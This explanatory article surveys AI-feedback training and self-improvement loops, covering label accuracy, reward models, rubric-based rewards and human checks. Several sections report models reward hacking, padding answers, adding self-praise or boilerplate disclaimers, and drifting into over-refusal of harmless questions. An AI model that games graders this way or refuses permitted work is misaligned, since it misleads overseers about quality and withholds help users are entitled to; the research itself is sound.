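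Results on summarising online posts help explain how weak labels can still work. Labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model matched people's choices on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest. But evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on the small model's labels to those from the untrained model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the labels came from the large model, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If most of the small model's errors were random, they would have largely cancelled out over tens of thousands of labels.

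In another experiment, researchers trained a model to be more helpful. A copy of the original model scored the answers of the model being trained from 1 to 10, and that model learned from the scores. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time. AI feedback could therefore improve helpfulness without a stronger judge, at least in a single round of training. The researchers didn't run the same experiment on harmlessness.

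### More wins but fewer good answers

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that a chatbot's win rate can rise even while its answers get worse. The researchers, at the Chinese company Tencent, trained a 13-billion-parameter chatbot on labels from GPT-3.5. Reviewers compared its answers with those from before the training, and also marked each answer satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and effectively helpful. In the table, "checked labels" refers to a second version of the method, which used reference answers for math and multiple-choice questions and extra examples of harmful answers.

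| Measure | Before training | Basic AI labels | Checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the model before training | – | 58.1% | 56.9% |
| Satisfactory answers | 62.9% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| Satisfactory answers to safety prompts | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Label accuracy, multiple choice | – | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Label accuracy, math | – | 55.6% | 80.0% |

With basic labels, the share of satisfactory answers fell by 4.58 percentage points even though reviewers preferred the new answers more often. Li and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that the wins came mostly from better style in answers that were already good. When asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, the original model correctly answered $28.75. The trained model won by giving the same answer and showing how to calculate the tip. On a question about a classical Chinese poem, the trained model added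 a long explanation that contained errors, which made its answer unsatisfactory.

GPT-3.5's labels on multiple-choice and math questions were close to random for correctness but tended to favour detailed, attractive answers. A reward model learns little from random errors, but it can learn to reward detail if the labels consistently favour it. An accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. The difference may explain why labels with low accuracy did no obvious harm in Google's summarisation experiment but did damage at Tencent.

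To check the labels, the researchers first had the AI compare each final answer with a known correct one. A correct answer always beat a wrong one. The AI compared the reasoning only when both answers were correct, and pairs of wrong answers got no label. Label accuracy rose to about 80%, and training then raised the share of satisfactory answers by 2.08 points instead of lowering it by 4.58.

These differences are small. On the 240 test prompts, the number of satisfactory answers fell from 151 to 140 with basic labels and rose to 156 with checked ones, and either change could be due to chance. Standard tests of knowledge, math and coding give stronger evidence. The average score on them fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps with basic labels but stayed at 47.3 with checked ones.

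The category results also complicate the explanation. Multiple-choice labels were the least accurate, but after basic training the model gave only one fewer satisfactory answer out of 20 in that category, and no fewer in math. The largest losses were in classifying text and extracting information, with three answers each. The model trained on checked labels gave three more satisfactory multiple-choice answers than the original model but no more in math, where all three versions gave 5 satisfactory answers out of 20. More accurate labels seem to have kept the model's general ability stable, but they didn't reliably improve the skills they covered.

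Safety improved even with the basic labels. On a set of 6,500 prompts about minority groups, the share of toxic answers fell from 1.84% to 0.76% after 360 steps, while the model lost ability in other areas. This supports the common view more directly than the label figures do. However, the harm was mostly overt, and a model that becomes more polite or refuses more often will score better on toxicity even if it knows no more than before. The reviewers' safety figures come from only 20 prompts, so each five-point rise represents one answer.

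Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was about 88% accurate at identifying harmful answers, far above the 56% for math labels. But GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-3.5, and it was detecting harm instead of ranking two answers, so the gap doesn't show that harm is easier to judge than math.

### When a small model gets harm backwards

With a weak enough labeller, harm can be harder to judge than helpfulness. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) used two early versions of Meta's LLaMA that hadn't been trained to follow instructions as labellers, trained reward models on their labels, and tested the reward models on 2,000 human preferences from Anthropic's data. The table also includes the corresponding results from Google, which used different test items from the same source.

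| Model that supplied the labels | Reward model's accuracy on harmlessness | Reward model's accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 69.7% | 67.8% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so both LLaMA models produced reward models that were worse than chance on harmlessness. The 7B result can't be just noise, because reversing all its choices would give an accuracy of 64.4%, higher than its accuracy on helpfulness. The labels contained usable information about harm, but they tended to favor the more harmful response.

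Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their prompts came from Constitutional AI, and some also asked for helpfulness, which can favour the answer that complies with a harmful request. A small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may also react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. Worked examples in the prompt raised the figure for LLaMA 30B to 57.0%, but LLaMA 7B still reached only 40.6%.

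The results fit the finding in *Constitutional AI* that harm identification improves with model size. They also show that harm isn't inherently easier to grade, since a labeller has to understand which answer the principle favours. Harmlessness labels may have improved more with scale because a smaller model misunderstood the instruction, a mistake that a larger model can avoid. But the three labellers differed in training as well as size, so the table can't isolate the effect of scale.

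Yang and colleagues' own method prompts the model once for a harmless answer and once for a harmful one, then labels the first as better without judging either. The two answers usually differ more than two answers to the same prompt, so the labels should be more accurate. With LLaMA 7B, the reward model's accuracy on harmlessness rose from 35.6% to 52.4%, and human evaluators clearly preferred the trained model to one trained on ordinary AI labels, for both harmlessness and helpfulness.

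In a further test, LLaMA 7B relabelled the same contrasting pairs by judging them. GPT-4 then compared the trained models and preferred the one with the original labels about 86% of the time on both criteria. With LLaMA 30B, GPT-4 had almost no preference, choosing the model with the original labels 55% of the time for harmlessness and 47% for helpfulness. The smaller model could write a good answer and a bad one on request but couldn't reliably tell them apart afterwards.

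### How laboratories divide the work now

More recent training uses AI to label helpfulness, a task that Constitutional AI left to people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, compared each pair four times with the order of the answers randomised. The researchers averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

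Keeping only pairs that clearly differ makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the close pairs. Close pairs matter more later in training, when the model's answers to a prompt are all reasonably good.

For safety, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and its safety reward model scored answers one at a time. It used comparisons for helpfulness. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 scored 87.0 on safety and 79.8 on hard chat in the first RewardBench. Taking the majority of six verdicts raised these scores to 89.5 and 82.6, leaving the gap at about seven points.

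DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of a reward model to grade correctness in math, coding and logic. The rules checked the final answer or ran the program on test cases. The researchers had found that large-scale training against a reward model leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. They had no such rules for general prompts, so they limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

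OpenAI combines the two criteria in a single reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Before reinforcement learning, an AI judge with access to the safety policy removes unsafe answers from the training examples. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores safety and another scores helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

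r = h × s

A seriously unsafe answer has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low h, so it gets little reward. A refusal that explains the risk and offers a useful alternative can get more, because the helpfulness score also counts indirect help.

The formula makes training depend on both scores being accurate. Suppose one answer is perfectly safe but only slightly helpful, with s = 1 and h = 0.4, while another commits a minor violation but is very helpful, with s = 0.7 and h = 0.9. The second earns a reward of 0.63 and the first only 0.40. The safety model therefore has to grade how serious a violation is, which is harder than spotting one. As the model being trained gets safer, s approaches 1 for nearly all its answers, and almost all the remaining differences in reward come from the helpfulness score.

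To evaluate the results, Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model label answers safe or unsafe and grade the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. They also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, people rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for a model trained to refuse. The raters found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%, with the rest tied. The new model also did better on the AI grades, which supports using such grades to choose between models.

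Some developers still rely on people to judge both harm and helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses annotators' preferences to train a helpfulness reward model based on Llama 3 70B, and expert-labeled data to train a safety reward model based on the smaller Llama 3 8B. The smaller model may be enough because the safety data consist of adversarial prompts and answers with harmful intent, where much of the harm is probably overt.

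More recently, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses written scales for both harm and helpfulness. An AI judge is prompted to grade helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the grade serves as a training reward. An answer that refuses a harmless request gets 1, one with minor gaps gets 4, and one that is fully and correctly helpful gets 5. The judge can tell a 1 from a 5 mostly by recognising a refusal, but to tell a 4 from a 5 it has to identify anything missing or wrong. The distinction between 4 and 5 matters most once the model has stopped refusing harmless requests.

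## Self-improvement on open-ended tasks

Most of the training runs described so far used one round of AI feedback. A self-improvement loop repeats the process, with a model grading its own answers or those of a similar model:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The judge scores them.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored highest.
4. The new model starts the next round, often as both writer and judge.

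In math and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can replace the judge. A proof checker rejects a flawed proof, however convincing it looks. There is no comparable check for a policy memo or an explanation of why the Roman Republic fell. On these tasks, a self-improvement loop can select only for what the judge notices, so the judge's accuracy limits how much each round can improve the answers.

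### How much one round can gain

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt and the judge picks its favourite. True quality and the judge's score both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of r between them. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in quality, in standard deviations, is

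gain = 1.77 × r

At r = 0.9, the gain is 1.59, which makes the chosen answer about as good as the model's 94th-percentile answer. At r = 0.3, the gain is 0.53, or about the 70th percentile. Writing more answers doesn't make up for a poor judge. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the gain at r = 0.3 would still be only 0.97.

The correlation among answers to the same prompt is the one that matters. For GPT-5 in Landesberg's test, the correlation across all prompts (0.47) would suggest a gain of 0.83, but the correlation within a prompt (0.27) gives a gain of only 0.48.

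If the judge's errors are random, a developer can reduce them by averaging. Sixteen independent scores per answer would raise r from 0.3 to 0.78 and the gain to 1.38. But averaging can't remove an error that the judge makes every time. Suppose the judge also rewards a style trait, such as confident phrasing, that varies as much as quality but has nothing to do with it:

score = Q + 2S

Here Q is quality and S is style. The score's correlation is 1/√5 (0.45) with quality and 2/√5 (0.89) with style. Picking the best of 16 raises quality by 0.79 standard deviations and style by 1.58. The answers get better, but their style changes twice as much as their quality because the scoring error is systematic. Random error would have slowed the improvement instead. If three rounds each had the same effect, the typical answer would be 4.7 standard deviations more confident, a level that the original model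 reached about once in a million answers.

Real reward training resembles this kind of selection quite closely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a ceiling on the gain from training on preferences:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality among answers, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. Picking the best of 16 answers gives a K of ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84. If data aren't the limit, the ceiling is 1.92 standard deviations, slightly above the 1.77 a perfect judge would achieve.

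To test the role of data, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that curve continues, repeating the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fits the main results almost as well and would put the figure at 150 million. The 70B model also graded the chosen answers, so the experiment measures how well the small models learned its preferences, not whether people would share them.

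### When the score rises and quality falls

Selection on a flawed score can eventually make answers worse, an effect called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI with a large reward model standing in for people. This "gold" model labelled comparisons, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed

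R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and any further selection lowers it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Independent, normally distributed noise can't cause such a fall. If the score is quality plus such noise, and r is the correlation between score and quality, then a fixed share of every rise in the score, r², is real. That share is 81% at r = 0.9 and only 9% at r = 0.3, but quality never goes down.

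Reward models held up better when they were larger or trained on more data. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline. GPT-4 judged the answers in that study, so the true decline may have been larger or smaller.

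### Models that grade themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built an early version of the full loop at Meta. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, giving up to 5 points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a training pair for DPO. The improved model then repeated the process once.

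| Measure | Final grader | Before self-grading | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| School math problems | Answer key | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions | Answer key | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| Answer length, compared with the start | Direct count | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

GPT-4 rated the later models' answers much higher, but the models' accuracy on questions with known answers fell slightly. Their answers also more than doubled in length, and judges often favour longer answers. The researchers also preferred the later models when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The loop therefore probably improved something people value, such as organisation or detail, but not knowledge or calculation. Yuan and colleagues likewise suggest that it mainly helped the model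 use its existing knowledge. They didn't evaluate safety.

The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds, although it received no further examples of grading. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to strengthen this effect by training the judge too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote the answers, graded each one 11 times, and compared pairs of its grades to decide which was more accurate. To stop answers from getting longer, the researchers chose the shortest of the answers that scored near the top.

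After four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for a similar loop that didn't train the judge. GPT-4 again graded the answers, with a correction for length. But the judge soon became less useful. The model preferred the higher of two conflicting grades 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, and its average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When nearly every answer gets close to full marks, the grades no longer show which answer to reinforce. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds, and its improved agreement with people didn't last.

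### Rubrics as rewards

By 2025, many developers had replaced the single grade with a rubric for each prompt. The judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

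On the original model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. The gap grew much larger during training. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that each judge had newly marked as met. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's new marks early in training and 65% by the end, compared with 15 to 21% of GPT-OSS-120B's, with no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini's errors were fairly rare on ordinary answers, but training made the answers that triggered them more common. A judge's accuracy before training can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy by the end.

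The two judges made the same kinds of error. They often passed a criterion that required two things when the answer had only one, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the exact claim. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

Even using the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, for training didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. When the panel was given the medical rubrics, it preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including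 something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubrics reward, and the number of false claims in the answers also grew.

No person compared the final answers. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as much as such experts agree with each other, but people might have penalized the extra length less than the panel did. The reversal is still strong evidence of a problem in the rubrics, because the same three models gave both verdicts.

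Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested systematic error more directly by adding a known bias to the reward. One AI judge graded each answer normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature: certain words, a particular layout, a blessing or self-praise. They tried each feature on two sets of prompts, and in six of the eight cases the small model Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus. Typically, the total reward kept rising while the normal grade stalled or fell.

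Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. On a set of instruction-following prompts, the model began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. Early in training, answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to do the task well, while answers containing self-praise were less likely to. A self-improvement loop may therefore pick up a bias soonest when the favoured feature usually accompanies good work, as length and detail often do.

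The same experiment shows why the choice of final grader matters. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the model that had learned self-praise from the instruction-following prompts scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. On a test of instruction following, the self-praising model scored lower, at 23.7 against 33.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the exploits happened to suit the Arena-Hard judge's preferences. A loop's gain on an AI-graded benchmark may therefore come partly from a bias that the grader shares with the training judge.

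### Models that write their own rubrics

A person or a stronger model usually supplies the rubric, which limits how much of the self-improvement loop a model can run alone. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the model being trained also researches and writes the rubrics for its next round. If the model learns what a good answer should contain, its rubrics can become more demanding as its answers improve.

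But *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model that writes its own criteria could earn a higher reward by choosing a few trivial ones. It proposes also scoring each answer against a fixed outside rubric, so that easy criteria alone won't earn the full reward.

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that a model can learn from criteria it wrote itself. The researchers had a model write criteria for its own reasoning and rewarded it only for meeting them, not for reaching the right answer. Its accuracy on reasoning tasks rose steadily, whereas random rewards brought no improvement and eventually caused sudden drops. Overly generous scoring can't explain the gain, because it was measured in accuracy. However, these tasks had checkable answers, and the same criteria might not help with a memo or an essay.

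A model can also apply a rubric to its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), each question has about 11 criteria, and the model being trained does the grading. This cut the time per training step by up to 30%. In preliminary tests, the model's grading didn't get worse during training. That is reassuring, but even a judge that never changes can be exploited, as GPT-4o-mini was.

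Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) did this in two stages, first teaching the model the format of judging and then improving its verdicts. The resulting judge had the best score at the time on RewardBench and also gave useful rewards for training other models. But RewardBench uses fixed pairs of answers, so a high score doesn't show how well the judge grades a model that has learned to exploit it.

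### Generating an answer and verifying it

Self-grading can work only if a model is better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. The gap is easy to see in sudoku, where checking a finished grid takes much less work than solving it, but less obvious in a medical explanation, where checking a claim may take the same knowledge as making it.

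Suppose a share p of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the next model learns to write answers like the accepted ones, the odds of a right answer change by a simple factor:

new odds = old odds × a/b

If the judge accepts 70% of right answers (a = 0.7) and 30% of wrong ones (b = 0.3), accuracy rises from 30% to 50% in one round, then to 70% and 84% in the next two. A mediocre judge is enough, as long as its errors stay random. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, a/b is 1 and accuracy doesn't improve.

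Now suppose the judge shares one of the model's false beliefs. At the start, 30% of the model's answers are right, 10% repeat the false belief, and 60% contain other errors. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers, all of those that repeat the false belief, and 20% of those with other errors.

| Round | Right | Ordinary errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 52% | 26% | 22% |
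| 2 | 61% | 8% | 32% |
| 3 | 59% | 2% | 39% |
| 4 | 55% | 0% | 45% |

The loop almost eliminates ordinary errors, but it reinforces the shared error more strongly than it reinforces right answers. Accuracy peaks after two rounds and then falls, even though the judge accepts a larger share of answers each round. The danger is greatest when a model grades itself, because judges tend to be more lenient with their own wrong answers.

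The evidence on the size of the gap is mixed. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the gap as what drives improvement, so progress slows as the gap narrows, even if it never closes completely. Experiments with small Phi and Llama models, mainly on math problems with known answers, support this. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that the gap isn't universal. It depends on the problem's difficulty and on the abilities of both the writer and the judge. Models that revise their answers without outside feedback sometimes make them worse.

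*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested self-improvement on one kind of puzzle, in which the solver works out who is lying. A 4-billion-parameter model taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but its feedback wasn't good enough to extend the improvement to puzzles with six to eight. A 1-billion-parameter model often changed correct solutions into wrong ones. Models with 12 billion or more parameters came closer to the results of training with true answers. The researchers could measure these outcomes because each puzzle has a single solution.

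Larger models should thus be able to run longer loops, but this may not hold for depth. The JudgeBench results suggest little or no gap between a model's ability to answer hard questions correctly and its ability to judge the answers. Nobody has a comparable measure of either ability for an essay or a research plan, because the same expert opinion would have to determine both how good the answer is and whether the judge was right.

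### Harm and quality in one reward

Developers usually want answers to be both harmless and helpful, so many combine the two grades in one reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) puts safety checks in the same "Essential" class as critical facts. If the harm grades are more accurate than the helpfulness grades, training will improve harmlessness more, even when the reward weights both equally.

Suppose harmlessness and quality vary independently, and the judge's harmlessness score correlates at 0.9 with true harmlessness while its quality score correlates at 0.3 with true quality. The developer standardises the two scores, adds them and picks the answer with the highest total out of 16. The table shows the expected gains in standard deviations.

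| Weight on harm : quality | Gain in harmlessness | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 1.59 | 0 |
| 1 : 1 | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 : 1 | 0 | 0.53 |

With equal weights, harmlessness improves three times as much as quality. Tripling the weight on quality makes the gains equal, but mostly because harmlessness improves less. A better quality judge would help more than any choice of weights. The example also assumes overt harm, and a judge of contextual harm may be as inaccurate as the quality judge.

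In practice the two goals also conflict, because a refusal is nearly always harmless but often unhelpful. Suppose a user asks a harmless question that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A good answer gets a helpfulness score of 0.9, and a polite refusal gets 0.3. The harm judge never flags refusals but wrongly flags some share of the good answers. If that share is above a certain threshold, the model gets a higher average reward by refusing. The table shows the threshold for two kinds of reward, and how it changes if the quality judge scores in a narrow band and gives the refusal 0.7 instead of 0.3.

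| Reward | Refusal scores 0.3 | Refusal scores 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, minus 5 if flagged | 12% | 4% |
| Helpfulness × safety, with safety 0 if flagged | 67% | 22% |

With a heavy penalty for harm, refusing earns more reward than answering even when the harm judge wrongly flags a fairly small share of harmless answers. If the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-5, that share must be much larger before refusing earns more. Both thresholds fall by about two-thirds when the helpfulness judge gives answers and refusals nearly the same score. The small gap between those scores causes the drop, rather than random errors in them, which would mostly cancel out over many prompts.

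A harm judge's false-alarm rate on each kind of question matters more than its overall rate. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers overall might flag 30% of those about medication doses, and the model would learn to refuse those questions in particular. Even the best reward models on RM-Bench leaned towards refusal, and a self-improvement loop can make that tendency permanent. Once the model refuses nearly every question on a topic, it writes few real answers for the judge to reward, so later rounds have little chance to correct it.

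Combined rewards can also produce answers that only look safe. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a model can satisfy many safety criteria by adding a standard disclaimer. An answer about chest pain might earn full safety marks for including "consult a doctor" even though its advice is wrong, and only the quality judge could detect the mistake.

### What periodic human grading adds

People can interrupt a loop in two ways, by supplying fresh labels for training or by checking whether the answers are really getting better. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the value of fresh labels. If a developer splits the same amount of training into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one, the final quality score is

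R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With k rounds of labelling, the extra gain is β × d × ln k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each additional round adds less. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail if the rounds become very short. They didn't test it with people.

Fresh labels help because they cover the answers the model writes now, including those that exploit the old reward model. They don't reduce the losses included in α, such as those from random noise, or correct the human raters' own mistakes. If raters reward a confident style, every new reward model will learn to reward it too.

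Checking progress takes far fewer labels than training. If people compare 200 of the new model's answers with the old model's, the standard error of the win rate is about 3.5 percentage points. That is usually precise enough to distinguish a real win rate of 40% from 50%, but distinguishing 47% from 50% would take more than 1,000 comparisons. Small losses in each round could therefore go unnoticed and add up, so it is safer to compare each new model with the original as well as with the previous one.

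The question raters are asked matters as much as the number of raters. In Tencent's HRLAIF experiment, reviewers preferred the trained model's answers more often even though fewer of them were satisfactory. A loop that rewards attractive writing could pass every pairwise check by people who don't have time to verify facts. Experts should at least check a sample of answers against sources and record the error rate each round.

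Between human checks, a developer can run cheaper automated ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family regrade the model's answers every 20 training steps. The warning sign is a widening gap between the two judges' scores, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. The method can't detect an error that both judges make, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges from different companies often share errors.

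Mahmoud and colleagues tested a way to tell when to stop training on a rubric without using a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. As long as this likelihood rises, the model is still learning what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until about the end. A developer can use this measure to decide when to stop training, but not to check whether the rubric describes good work.

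### How far loops can go

Some researchers expect better judges, rubrics and reference answers to extend self-improvement loops to open-ended work. Part of the evidence supports them. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge cut the number of wrongly credited criteria by a factor of about seven. It also reduced the fall in overall quality, as judged without rubrics, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Judges have improved a great deal since 2024, and people can add criteria to a rubric whenever they spot an exploit. But overall quality still fell during training with the better judge, so these results don't show that the loop works.

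Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Because people judged the final work, this is better evidence about quality than a win rate from GPT-4. Epoch AI similarly found that no tested model met its standard for employees.

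Neither result shows that weak judges caused the difference. Agents may also fail at research because the work is long, training data are scarce, or one early mistake spoils everything that follows. The two positions are partly compatible, since loops could improve open-ended work every year while progress on checkable tasks stays faster and the gap keeps growing.

The disagreement depends largely on how much work it takes to create an outside standard. A physician can write a rubric for a common question about chest pain once, and a loop can use it for thousands of answers. For a new research question, writing a good rubric may require most of the work of answering it. Loops should therefore spread first to open-ended tasks that recur in similar forms, such as routine medical or legal questions, and last to original work.

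Training on checkable tasks could also improve a model's open-ended work. A model that learns careful reasoning from math and code might become a better judge of arguments in general, as reasoning models' strong JudgeBench results suggest. To test this, researchers could train a model only on checkable tasks and have experts grade its essays, research plans and advice after each round, without knowing which version wrote them.
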